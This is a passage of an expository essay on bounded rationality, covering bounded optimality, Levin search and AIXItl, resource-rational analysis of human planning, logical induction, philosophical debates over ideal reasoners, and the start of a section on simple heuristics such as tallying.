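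The machine reads postcodes with neural networks of different sizes, and larger ones are slower but more accurate. In the main simulation, a network that runs for *t* seconds is right with probability 1 − e^(−0.9*t*), which is 59% for one second, 83% for two and 97% for four. A program is a list of networks to run in order. When the signal comes, the machine uses the answer from the most accurate network that has finished.

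If the time until the next letter is known, the best program is the most accurate single network that can finish in time. A single network is also best if there is no deadline but each second lowers the score by a fixed amount. But if the deadline is uncertain, a series of networks can do better. Suppose the next letter is equally likely to come after just over two seconds or just over six, and a rejected letter scores nothing.

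| Program | Correct if the gap is 2 seconds | Correct if the gap is 6 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second network | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 6-second network | 0% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 2-second network, then 4-second network | 83% | 97% | 90% |

The simulation used 40 networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and letters that arrived at random. The machine earned the most per second when about six letters arrived each minute. At that rate, the best series scored about 7% more than the best single network on the same hardware. When Russell and Subramanian made the gaps between letters more variable but kept the average at 20 seconds, the performance of the best series hardly changed, and its lead over the best single network grew.

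They also tried two rules of thumb, and how well each worked depended on how fast the letters came. The first used the network that would finish in time for half the letters. It matched the best single network when letters arrived every two seconds or faster, but did far worse when the average gap was more than five seconds. The second used the network that would finish in time for 90% of the letters. It did badly when letters came quickly and well when they came more slowly.

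To find the best series, the designer only has to decide which networks to include, because there is always a best series that runs from the fastest and least accurate network to the slowest and most accurate. With 40 networks there are still about a trillion possibilities, but a method that builds the series step by step needs only around a million operations. The result is the best arrangement of these 40 networks, though a program that read postcodes in an entirely different way might beat it.

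### Where the two shortages appear in the definition

The environments **E** and their probabilities p represent the assumptions about the world, and the machine M represents the limit on computation. If M were infinitely fast, bounded optimality would become perfect rationality, but the best program would still depend on p. If the designer knew exactly which environment the agent would face, p would give that environment a probability of 1, but the program would still have to run on M.

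A sorting machine can fail because of a wrong assumption about the world or because it computes too slowly. Suppose its designer trained the networks on American handwriting and the machine is used in Germany, where people often write a 1 with a long upstroke that makes it look like an American 7. A faster chip would not help there, but it might be all the machine needs in the Christmas rush. The machine's designer has to provide p, just as someone has to choose AIXI's prior, and bounded optimality with a bad p can be as useless as AIXI with a dogmatic prior.

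Running a quick network before a slow one helps only when the machine is slow and its deadline is uncertain, so it doesn't fit neatly into either kind of heuristic. With an infinitely fast chip, the machine would run only its most accurate network. If it were given every letter's arrival time in advance, it would run only the network that best fitted each gap between letters.

### Optimal up to a faster machine

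Strict bounded optimality is fragile, because a program loses it as soon as someone finds a way to save a single useful instruction. Complexity theorists avoid this problem by ignoring constant factors in running time. Russell and Subramanian do something similar with *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program *l* has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

V*(*l*, kM, n) ≥ V*(*l*′, M, n) for every program *l*′ and every n > n₀

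Here n measures an environment's complexity, for example the number of cities on a salesman's tour. V* is the program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine made k times faster (or given k times as much memory). The program may need a faster machine to do as well as the best program on the original one, but the required speed-up must not grow with n. Russell and Subramanian speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because letters would keep arriving during the extra time.

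Under the looser standard, a designer can build one program for many deadlines. Suppose an agent has three decision rules. The first takes 2 seconds and has an expected score of 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and scores 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and scores 0.7. The designer finds the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4 and 8 seconds, and runs these programs one after another. No rule can finish in 1 second. The first rule is best for 2 or 4 seconds, and the third is best for 8, so the combined program runs the first rule twice and then the third.

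On a machine four times as fast, this program has an answer worth 0.2 after half a second and one worth 0.7 after 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first ten seconds, no arrangement of the three rules on the original machine can average more than 0.25. One arrangement that averages 0.25 runs the first rule and then the second, so it has an answer worth 0.2 after two seconds and one worth 0.5 after seven. The universal program on the faster machine does at least as well at every moment.

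The factor of four comes from the doubling. As with the restarted procedures of Zilberstein and Russell, the last completed run had at least a quarter of the total time, and a machine four times as fast makes up for the rest. (The factor is larger if the programs for the separate deadlines need a faster machine themselves.)

The program also needs a rule for when to stop. If a signal announces the deadline, the program can run until then. If each second of delay makes the answer less valuable, the designer must set a target quality, and the program stops at the first answer that reaches it. This is Simon's satisficing, and here the result is provably close to the best possible. But the right target depends on how much value is lost per second, so someone has to work out the target first.

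### Levin search

Russell and Subramanian's construction needs a good program for each deadline. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that solves problems without being given a good program, as long as a computer can quickly check whether a proposed answer is right. It runs every possible program at once and gives shorter programs more time.

Nobody has to know in advance which program will succeed, because every program gets a share of the computing time. A program of L bits gets a share of 2⁻ᴸ, and the programs are written so that the shares add up to no more than 1. The computer checks each answer a program produces and stops when one passes. Suppose a 20-bit program would solve the problem in 1,000 steps, including the check. It gets one step in every 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, so it finishes after about a billion steps in total. Many computers could do this in about a second,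 not counting the work of switching between programs.

The slowdown factor, 2ᴸ, depends on the length of the successful program but not on the size of the problem. This has a strange consequence for the host who needs a guest list that meets all her conditions. If any program can efficiently find an acceptable list whenever one exists, then Levin search can too. So if satisfiability has an efficient solution after all, we already have an algorithm that finds acceptable lists efficiently, without knowing that it does. (If no acceptable list exists, the search never ends.)

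The drawback is that 2ᴸ grows quickly with L. If the shortest program that solves a problem in 1,000 steps has 60 bits (less than eight characters of ordinary text) instead of 20, a computer running a billion steps a second would need about 36,000 years to finish.

### AIXItl

An agent usually can't check its answers as the host can check a guest list, because it doesn't see an action's long-term results until it has acted. For AIXItl, the computable version of AIXI, Hutter uses proofs instead. The designer sets limits on the length of the programs (*l* bits), on their running time in each cycle (*t* steps) and on the length of the proofs. Each candidate program must produce both an action and an estimate of the future reward it will earn. AIXItl then works as follows:

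1. Before it acts at all, it goes through every proof up to the length limit. It keeps each program for which it finds a proof that the program never overestimates its own reward, where AIXI's weighted mixture of environments determines the true figure.
2. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs for up to *t* steps each.
3. It takes the action of the program with the highest estimate.

The proofs ensure that a program's estimate of its reward is accepted only if its expected reward is at least that high. Without them, a program that always estimated its reward at the maximum would be chosen every time, however badly it acted.

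Hutter argues that AIXItl is more intelligent, by his measure, than any other agent with the same limits of *t* and *l*. But it has about 2ˡ programs to run, so each cycle takes on the order of *t* × 2ˡ steps. If *l* is 100, that is more than 10³⁰ steps, even if every program runs for only one step. A computer that carried out a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to choose a single action. A program that drives a car would need to be much longer than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters.

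AIXItl also has an unfair advantage over the programs it is compared with, since it uses about 2ˡ times the computation each of them is allowed. A fair comparison would be with programs that can also use *t* × 2ˡ steps per cycle, but Hutter's result doesn't cover those. So AIXItl may not be bounded-optimal on the machine that runs it.

### Why the constant matters

Levin search and AIXItl show that the only thing missing from a general problem solver is speed. They give little guidance on which heuristics a real machine should use, because they ignore factors far larger than the savings from practical heuristics. At its best, alpha-beta pruning reduces the work of looking six turns ahead in chess by a factor of about 13,500. That is a huge saving for a programmer, but a guarantee that ignores a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ gives no reason to prefer a program that prunes to one that doesn't.

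Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an asymptotically bounded-optimal program for an interesting problem "unless *k* were enormous". Their own factor of four is practical because an engineer can buy a machine that is four times as fast. A designer can only reduce a factor like 2¹⁰⁰ to a practical size by using knowledge about the particular problem, such as the Manhattan distance for the 8-puzzle. The search for good heuristics consists mostly of this work, which the universal constructions leave out.

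### Minds as limited machines

Psychologists can turn the question around. An engineer knows the machine and looks for the best program, while a psychologist sees what people do and tries to work out why it might be a good way to use a human brain. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths call this *resource-rational analysis*. In slightly simplified notation, their formula for the best heuristic is:

h* = argmax { E[utility of the result | h, E, B] − E[cost of time and resources | h, E, B] }, over all h in H_B

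B is the brain, and H_B is the set of heuristics it can carry out. The E before each square bracket means expected value, and the E inside the brackets is the environment. The brain replaces Russell and Subramanian's machine, and the heuristics replace its programs. The main addition is an explicit cost, because a brain that works on one problem can't use the same time and attention for another.

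To apply the formula, researchers first describe the problem people have to solve. They then propose a set of mental operations and how much computation each one takes, calculate the best strategy, and compare it with what people do. If the two don't match, they revise their assumptions and try again. *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to reading.

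Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, score a planning strategy by its expected total reward minus λ × N, where N is the expected number of planning operations and λ is the penalty for each one. A computer can then search for the strategy with the highest score, a process called *automatic strategy discovery*.

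### Computing a strategy and teaching it to people

If the best strategy is better than the one people use, it should be possible to teach it to them. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, tested this with a game in which players move a spider from the centre of a web to its edge in three steps. Each place on the web hides a gain or loss of 2 or 4 points at the first step, 4 or 8 at the second, and 24 or 48 at the third. Before moving, players can click on any place to see what it holds, losing one point per click.

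Any path is worth 0 on average to someone who hasn't looked. If she clicks on a first-step place, she can go there if it holds a gain and avoid it otherwise, which raises her expected score by 1.5 points before the fee. The same calculation for a place at the edge gives 18 points. The best strategy, which Callaway and colleagues computed exactly, is therefore to start at the edge. If she finds a gain of 48, she goes straight there without looking at anything along the way. If she has looked at every place on the edge and no single one is best, she works backwards from there.

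They assigned 151 people to three groups, and everyone played 10 practice rounds and 20 test rounds. The first group got feedback on its planning. After a poor click, these players saw where they should have clicked and had to wait, with longer waits for worse clicks. The second group got feedback only on its first move, such as "You should have moved left", and the third got none. In the table, 0 is the score for random paths and 100 is the best possible score.

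| Feedback in practice | Test score | Test rounds in which the first click was at the edge |
|---|---|---|
| On planning | 94.4 | 97.7% |
| On moves | 73.5 | 64.5% |
| None | 77.0 | 66.1% |

The benefit of planning feedback carried over to a larger, five-step game about airline routes. Even a day later, people trained with it scored 81, while those without feedback scored 58. The benefit was much weaker in a quite different-looking task, where players planned a cheap road trip that had to end in a city with an airport, and hotel prices varied most in those cities. People given planning feedback scored 52, compared with 44 for those who practiced without feedback and 49 for those given feedback on their moves. The difference between 52 and 49 could easily be chance.

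The strategy is good only because the largest gains and losses are at the edge. When Callaway and colleagues gave all three steps the same range of rewards, the best strategy was more complicated. People also kept using the strategy they had learned in a web where it had no particular advantage, so they seem to have learned it as a habit without learning when to use it.

The game also differs from the theory in that a click reveals a hidden fact, so by the full-knowledge test these players are short of information, not computation. Callaway and colleagues use clicks as a stand-in for mental steps, which nobody can observe, and they admit that players may also plan in ways the clicks don't show. The experiment therefore directly shows only that people can learn to look for information in a better order.

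### Shortcuts for finding shortcuts

Computing the best strategy can also take too long, because the number of possible states of belief grows exponentially with the number of places. Consul and colleagues used a shortcut that assumes goals differ much more in value than the paths to them do. Their program first looks for a strategy for choosing a goal, then for one for planning a path to it. With five goals, this reduced the time per planning problem from 203 seconds to 9, and the resulting strategy scored about the same. In an experiment with 168 people, those who watched demonstrations of a strategy found this way later averaged 204 points a round, compared with 177 for those who had only practised.

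Consul and colleagues then tested an environment that violated the assumption. They added a place on the way to each goal with a 10% chance of a 1,500-point loss. A strategy that stuck to its first goal now lost 80 points a round on average, while one that could switch goals after finding one of these losses gained 51. People who watched the inflexible strategy did no better than people who had seen no demonstration. The shortcut saved computing time in both environments but led to good advice only in the one that matched its assumption.

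### Can the costs be made to fit any behaviour?

Critics can object that resource-rational analysis explains too much. Nobody can measure directly in the brain how much time or effort a thought takes, so a researcher can assume whatever amount makes people's behaviour look optimal. The driver who imagines possible traffic patterns should imagine one if acting takes 30 times as long as imagining a pattern, and three if it takes 50 times as long, so a researcher can make either choice look rational by assuming the right ratio. Researchers can also choose what to penalise. *Decision, Inference, and Information* mentions both the effort of deliberation and departures from a default policy.

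One reply is that mental effort can't justify just any behaviour if every mental step must be assumed to take the same effort. In the spider game, changing the fee for a click changes how many places a player should look at, but gives her no reason to start with the first step, where a click is so much less useful. Yet people without planning feedback started somewhere other than the edge in about a third of the rounds. Under the theory, this is a mistake, and training largely removed it. A researcher could still defend the original behaviour by supposing that distant places are harder to think about, but would need independent evidence for that. In a similar game, the best strategy stayed the same when Consul and colleagues raised the fee for looking at a goal to as much as ten times the original.

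Researchers can also measure or control the benefits and drawbacks of thinking separately from the behaviour they want to explain. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a chess engine to estimate how much a player could gain by thinking longer about a position. Players spent more time on positions where they had more to gain, and their timing also reflected the disadvantage of using up the clock. Experiments on anchoring, where a starting number influences people's later estimates, have varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. The objection is therefore fair against a study that infers the drawbacks of thinking from the same choices it explains, but much weaker when those drawbacks are fixed beforehand.

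It is also unclear how people would have acquired optimal heuristics. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* proves that the problem evolution would have to solve to produce a resource-rational mind is intractable. If so, we have no reason to expect human heuristics to be exactly optimal, though evolution and learning could still have found good ones. The optimum is then most useful as a source of hypotheses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) similarly describes the older method behind resource-rational analysis as a way to narrow down the possible explanations of what people do.

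## Must a rational reasoner know everything its beliefs imply?

Bounded optimality is a way to judge an agent's program by its results, but it doesn't specify what the agent should believe about a calculation it hasn't finished. Someone who has to guess whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, without time to compute it, would sensibly assign a probability of about 10%, but standard probability theory doesn't allow this.

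The problem comes from the uncontroversial rule that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". Anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then be just as certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, probability theory requires them to give the claim that it is a probability of 0. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use this example to show that the theory assumes *logical omniscience*, knowledge of everything that follows from what one knows. I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

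*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about something that follows from what one knows but that one hasn't worked out. For example, suppose a machine shows "odd" or "even" depending on the 87,653rd digit of pi. Anyone who knows this can calculate what it will show, but may be uncertain until they do. If the machine instead shows the result of a hidden dice roll, thinking can't reveal the answer. The chess player's doubts about her next move are logical uncertainty, while the city guesser's doubts are like those about the dice roll.

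Scientists face logical uncertainty too. Astronomers knew about an oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published general relativity, which explained it. Physicists rightly counted this in the theory's favour, although all they had learned was that the theory implied the orbit they already knew. A logically omniscient reasoner would have considered every theory and all its implications from the start, so an old observation could never raise its confidence in a theory.

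### Hacking's proposal

In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed tying coherence to what a person has worked out. Someone can know that P is true and that P implies Q, yet not know Q, because she has never considered the two together. On Hacking's view, her probabilities have to respect an implication only once she knows about it.

A reasoner who doesn't know whether 8,051 is prime can still estimate the probability. Around 8,000, about one number in nine is prime, but the share is about 42% among those not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Since 8,051 is one of these, 42% is a reasonable first guess. If she finds that 7, 11 and 13 don't divide it either, she should raise her estimate to about 58%. In fact 8,051 is 83 × 97, so standard probability theory requires her to assign a probability of 0 throughout, while Hacking's version requires this only when she discovers the factors.

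The proposal also weakens the usual argument for standard probability theory, which is that a rational person's probabilities should never lead her to accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But a friend who knows that 8,051 is not prime could sell her a ticket for 42 cents that pays $1 if it is, and she would be certain to lose. She would have to be logically omniscient to be safe from everyone who might know more mathematics than she does. The philosopher Ellery Eells made this point in 1990, and both he and Hacking wanted a weaker standard.

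Hacking's proposal allows a reasoner to be uncertain but gives her little help with how uncertain to be. If she is considering whether a number is prime, then until she finds a factor, the proposal doesn't rule out a probability of 1% or 99%. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open the hardest question, which is how to assign probabilities when she suspects a connection between statements but hasn't proved it.

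### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of betting but limit the bookmaker's computing power. A good reasoner doesn't have to be safe from a bookmaker who knows all of mathematics, only from betting strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently. Their model, *logical induction*, works as follows:

1. Each day, a slow theorem prover adds statements to a list of proven results.
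2. The reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 42 cents represents a probability of 42%. The reasoner has to buy and sell at these prices.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a program, and the time it takes to plan its trades for day *n* can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
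4. A *world* assigns true or false to every statement. On each day, a trader's holdings have a value in each world that is still compatible with the list of proven results.
5. A trader *exploits* the market if those values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without any limit.

In symbols, write T₁, T₂ and so on for a trader's daily trades, Dₙ for the results proven by day *n*, and W(…) for the value of a set of holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set

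{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n ≥ 1, W compatible with Dₙ }

is bounded below but not above. A reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 10, the trader never risks more than $4.50, the price of its first nine shares. It then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the market.

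A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose the theorem prover shows that at least one of two statements is true but can never prove either one separately. A trader that has bought ten shares in the first at 20 cents each and ten in the second at 30 cents each has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10 in every remaining world. The traders therefore push the reasoner towards consistent beliefs as well as true ones.

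### How to set prices that nobody can exploit

Setting such prices looks difficult because traders can react to them. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm first combines the traders into one fund, adding one each day from a list of all efficient traders and limiting how much each can lose. Traders further down the list get smaller shares of the fund. The algorithm then looks for prices at which the fund can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from its trades on day *n*, whatever the truth turns out to be. The fund's total gain therefore stays below $1, the sum of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on. This means no single trader can exploit the market. If one could, the fund would too, because it holds a fixed share in that trader and its possible losses on all the others are limited.

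Prices like these exist only because the model requires traders to change their orders gradually as prices change. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. It is true and worth buying at 49 cents, but false and worth selling at 50. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader that must switch gradually passes through a price at which it neither buys nor sells, and the algorithm can use that price.

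### What the prices show about unproved statements

The reasoner learns patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input but takes much longer with each one, and there is no general proof that its outputs are limited to those numbers. The theorem prover can confirm each case only by running the program. On day *n*, the reasoner still has a long wait for a proof about input *n*, yet its probability that the output is 0, 1 or 2 approaches 100% as *n* grows. This probability acts as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, gain at least a cent and repeat. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

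The reasoner also learns how statements relate to one another. It may have no idea which of the three outputs the program will produce, but the probabilities it gives them will add up to nearly 100%. If no efficient method can predict the distant digits of pi, the reasoner's probability that one of them is a 7 approaches 10%, an answer that standard probability theory rules out.

The price a logical inductor assigns to each statement converges over time, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price approaches 1 if the theorem prover can prove the statement, 0 if it can disprove it, and a value in between if it can do neither. A logical inductor therefore becomes logically omniscient about everything provable, but only in the limit of infinite time.

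Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, list twelve features that people have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty. They designed logical induction to have two of them, being computable and being hard to exploit, and proved that the other ten follow. This is good evidence that the logical induction criterion captures something important about reasoning with limited computation. But a longer list would include features that no theory can combine. For example, no computable method can both be consistent in the limit and become certain of every general truth about numbers as it sees more examples.

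### Why logical induction is not a shortcut

Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal". The algorithm finds prices for statements by trying one list of prices after another. With only 20 statements and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ possible lists, and the prices have to become more precise every day.

There is also no general way to calculate how long the reasoner needs to reach a good answer. Suppose a formula gave the day after which the price of any provable statement would stay above 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on. A computer could then decide whether any given statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price was ever lower than the formula allows. One of the two searches would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement settles below $1. But no computer can decide provability in any theory rich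 enough to describe computer programs, so the formula can't exist.

A logical inductor's guarantees apply only in the long run. It would still meet the logical induction criterion if its prices were nonsense on any finite number of days, so it could give the composite number 8,051 a 99% chance of being prime for the first billion days. Its early beliefs also depend on how the designer orders the list of traders, much as Solomonoff's prior depends on the choice of machine that defines it.

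A logical inductor doesn't do metareasoning either. Nobody can direct it to concentrate on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. So Garrabrant and colleagues compare their work with Solomonoff's theory rather than with practical methods for estimating probabilities. They hope their work will inspire useful algorithms, as Solomonoff's did, and help researchers model reasoners that aren't logically omniscient.

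### From beliefs to choices

The same difficulty arises for choice as for belief, because a theory that assumes logical omniscience may give no usable advice to an agent that can't work out which of its options is best. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer propose a standard for an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. Hypotheses compete for influence over the agent by predicting high rewards for following them. Roughly, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that deliver the rewards they predict.

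Suppose an agent must choose each day between 60 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some very distant digit of pi is even. One hypothesis is that the ticket is the better choice and will pay 90 cents on average. The agent tries it and finds that tickets pay only about 50 cents on average, so it stops trusting that hypothesis. Another hypothesis is that the sure 60 cents is the better choice, and the agent receives the predicted amount every time it acts on this hypothesis. The agent comes to follow it without computing any digits of pi. It must keep testing the alternatives, but it can do so less and less often, so the tests need not reduce its average reward in the long run.

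Agents with limited computation can meet this standard, which is its main advantage over theories that require omniscience. It applies to how an agent learns over many decisions, not to any single choice.

### Do limits excuse a reasoner or change the standard?

These theories describe what a limited reasoner could achieve, but philosophers also disagree about what it *ought* to achieve. A common starting point is that people ought not to hold inconsistent beliefs, since at least one of them must be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* describes a problem that Christopher Cherniak raised in 1986. With 140 logically independent beliefs, there are about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations of true and false, and an extremely fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years to check them all. (The article calls these pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs.)

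Checking beliefs in pairs can miss an inconsistency. "Ann or Bob is coming", "Ann isn't coming" and "Bob isn't coming" can't all be true, although any two of them can. Checking a whole set of beliefs for consistency is the satisfiability problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case.

Some philosophers say that such limits excuse people for falling short but don't change the standard. Nobody blames young children for being unable to run a mile in under four minutes, but they still aren't excellent runners. Likewise, a reflective adult who checks many of her beliefs for consistency seems more rational than a child who checks few, even though neither could check them all. These philosophers also compare the ideal reasoner to the frictionless surfaces in introductory physics, which don't exist but help explain how real objects move.

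One weakness of the physics comparison is that physicists add friction later and regard the result as a better model, while many philosophers treat the ideal reasoner as the final standard. An ideal reasoner also might not reason at all, because it would never have to infer one belief from another.

Other philosophers think that limits change what a reasoner ought to do. Cherniak's theory of *minimal rationality* requires a person to make some, but not all, of the inferences that would be useful to her. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman went further and argued that people shouldn't make most of the inferences available to them, even easy ones, because one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities. From "it is raining", for example, someone could infer "it is raining or Paris is in Spain", "it is raining or Paris is in Peru" and so on without end.

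Harman also denied that an implication determines what someone should believe. Suppose a woman believes that her local bakery opens every morning, which implies that it is open now. When she arrives and finds it shut, she should give up her original belief instead of concluding that the bakery is open. The implication shows that she can't consistently keep all her beliefs, but not which one to drop. Harman thought that if she can't tell which to drop, she might reasonably live with the inconsistency for a while, provided she avoids relying on it.

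A defender of the ideal can reply that clutter is a problem only for limited memories. That is true, and it makes Harman's principle a time-saving heuristic in the broad sense that includes saving memory, because a mind with unlimited storage and computation wouldn't need it. But people with ordinary memories should still follow it. The two sides mostly agree on that practical question, since hardly anyone recommends deriving trivial consequences, but they disagree about whether failing to derive them is a flaw.

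Matching the probabilities of a logically omniscient being can't be all there is to rationality. Such a being would give 8,051 no chance of being prime, because it equals 83 × 97. Someone who declares this for no reason matches that probability exactly, while someone who carefully works out a 42% chance doesn't, yet the careful reasoner is clearly more rational. A standard of rationality also has to take into account what a person could have worked out and how she reached her answer. A defender of omniscience can keep it as a measure of correctness, but needs a second standard to judge reasoning.

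### Is it always better to be closer to the ideal?

Even if nobody can reach the ideal, getting as close as possible might still be good advice. The philosopher Julia Staffel defends a version of this idea in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), arguing that people whose probabilities are nearly coherent can get some of the benefits of full coherence, including greater accuracy and smaller guaranteed losses from bets.

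Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and a 40% chance that it will stay dry. These should add up to 100%, so she could lower both by 15 points, or go only halfway and lower both by 7.5. In the table, her guaranteed loss is what she loses if she buys two tickets at prices she considers fair, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. Her error is the sum of the squared differences between her probabilities and the truth, counting a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0.

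| Chance of rain and of no rain | Guaranteed loss | Error if it rains | Error if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 30 cents | 0.170 | 1.170 |
| 82.5% and 32.5% | 15 cents | 0.136 | 1.136 |
| 75% and 25% | 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 |
| 60% and 40% | 0 | 0.320 | 0.720 |

Moving towards 75% and 25% reduces her error whether or not it rains, even if she goes only halfway. But the last row shows that if she becomes coherent by lowering only her probability for rain, her error nearly doubles when it rains.

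Economists call a more general version of this difficulty the *theory of the second best*. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Similarly, acquiring a few more features of an ideal reasoner could make someone worse off if she can't have them all. An ideal reasoner never gives extra credit to a theory for explaining old evidence, because it has always known what every theory implies. A physicist who copied this habit without knowing everything that theories imply would have ignored Mercury's orbit when judging general relativity.

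Staffel's argument still holds despite this objection if "closer" means closer along a path that reliably brings benefits, as in the first three rows. But it is harder to follow as advice. The woman can see that her probabilities for rain and no rain add up to more than 100%, and she knows how to correct them. When she gives 8,051 a 42% chance of being prime, the nearest coherent probability is 0, but she can't know this without finding the factors or some other proof. Even checking whether a set of probabilities is coherent can be as hard as satisfiability. For example, if the dinner host gives each of her conditions a probability of 1, her probabilities are coherent only if some guest list meets them all.

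### The dispute over strong Bayesianism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, argues against a broader use of the ideal in *Against strong bayesianism*. *Bayesianism* here means treating beliefs as probabilities and updating them on evidence by Bayes' rule. Ngo disputes the claim that an ideal Bayesian reasoner sets the standard for all reasoning, so that the successes and failures of any other method can be explained by reference to it. He does not object to Bayesian statistics.

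Ngo begins with the philosopher Ned Block's Blockhead, an imaginary machine that looks up all its responses in a gigantic table. If the table contained the best action for every situation that could arise in the next million years, Blockhead would behave perfectly, but nobody would study it to learn how thinking works. He believes the same is true of a reasoner that uses Solomonoff's prior, because it simulates every possible universe, which is a different activity from thinking and only happens to give the same results in the limit.

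Ngo then imagines an agnostic called Alice who tries to become more like an ideal Bayesian. She proposes considering as many far-fetched hypotheses as she can, making each one a complete description of the universe, and calculating her probabilities to more decimal places. She also wants to stop testing her theories by making predictions, since an ideal Bayesian could judge them just as well after seeing the evidence. Her Bayesian friend Bob rejects every suggestion. The remaining advice is to update often, think in probabilities and start from how common something is. Ngo thinks this advice is good but would be better justified if people defended each part separately.

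One reader replied that many of Bob's answers follow naturally from strong Bayesianism, and that where they don't, Bob is wrong and strong Bayesianism is right. The reader's example was that it can be useful to work out how likely a far-fetched hypothesis is. Another reader added that a Bayesian can accept that computing takes time and that a quick approximation is often better, just as an artillery officer can believe in general relativity and still use Newton's equations. These are fair replies to the dialogue. Ngo conceded that he hadn't properly answered the claim that approximations work to the extent that they match the ideal, and he replaced the quotation expressing that claim with another.

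Another reply is that scientists often learn about real systems from limiting cases. Thermodynamics treats a gas as if it had infinitely many particles, and programmers compare algorithms by how they perform as problems grow. Ngo accepts that this often works, but thinks researchers should check that it does in each new field. Some methods for multiplying matrices, for instance, are the fastest known for enormous matrices but useless at any practical size.

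The ideal has also helped people find mistakes. One reader described working on a large company's spelling and grammar checker, whose code was so tangled that nobody remembered how it worked. The reader realised that the program was combining a prior with evidence, and noticed that it weighted the two differently for no good reason. This led to the discovery that the company had been testing the program partly on its own training data. The checker performed better after the team fixed the test and removed the freedom to adjust the weights separately. Knowing the theory exposed an error that other people had missed, though the story doesn't show that all good reasoning is Bayesian.

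Ngo is less impressed by how Bayesian methods perform in practice, because large neural networks often do better. A critic replied that neural networks need a lot of data, and that Bayesian methods work better for a small company with only a few thousand examples. Neither point settles whether Bayes' rule is the standard for all thought. The rule also provides no way to come up with new hypotheses. If someone considers only straight lines and the data follow a curve, she will end up with the best straight line no matter how long she updates.

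The strongest defence compares the ideal reasoner to the Carnot engine, a theoretical engine with the highest possible efficiency. Its equations alone won't make a car go faster, but a good engine designer should still know them. The comparison works because engineers can calculate the Carnot engine's efficiency and measure how far a real engine falls short of it. Researchers can sometimes do the same for reasoning. Callaway and colleagues could compare their learned policy's score with the best possible one because their problems were small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Nobody can calculate the best possible score for a physicist choosing between theories, so she can use the ideal to identify mistakes to look for, but not to measure how well she is doing.

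## Why can a simple rule predict better than a method that uses all the data?

Simple rules have beaten standard statistical methods at prediction, on computers that could run either in an instant. Before these results, psychologists had long assumed that a rule that ignores most of the evidence ought to predict worse than a method that uses all of it, because an ideal Bayesian reasoner would never ignore relevant evidence it already had. In their 1993 book on how people choose decision strategies, for example, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson treated simple rules as a way to save effort by giving up some accuracy.

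In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) distinguish two reasons for using a simple rule. One is the *accuracy-effort trade-off*: information and computation take time and effort, so people use rules that are less accurate than a more thorough strategy would be. The other is the *less-is-more effect*, in which more information or computation lowers accuracy beyond some point. This effect would give people a reason to use simple rules even if information and computation took no time or effort, when the trade-off would no longer give them one.

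### Tallying and take-the-best

The two best-known rules answer questions such as "which of these two cities is larger?" from *cues*, features that help to predict the answer. *Tallying* has three steps:

1. For each cue, decide whether having the feature points to a larger or a smaller city. This is the cue's direction.
2. Count the cues in favour of each city.
3. Choose the city with more cues in its favour, and guess if there is a tie.

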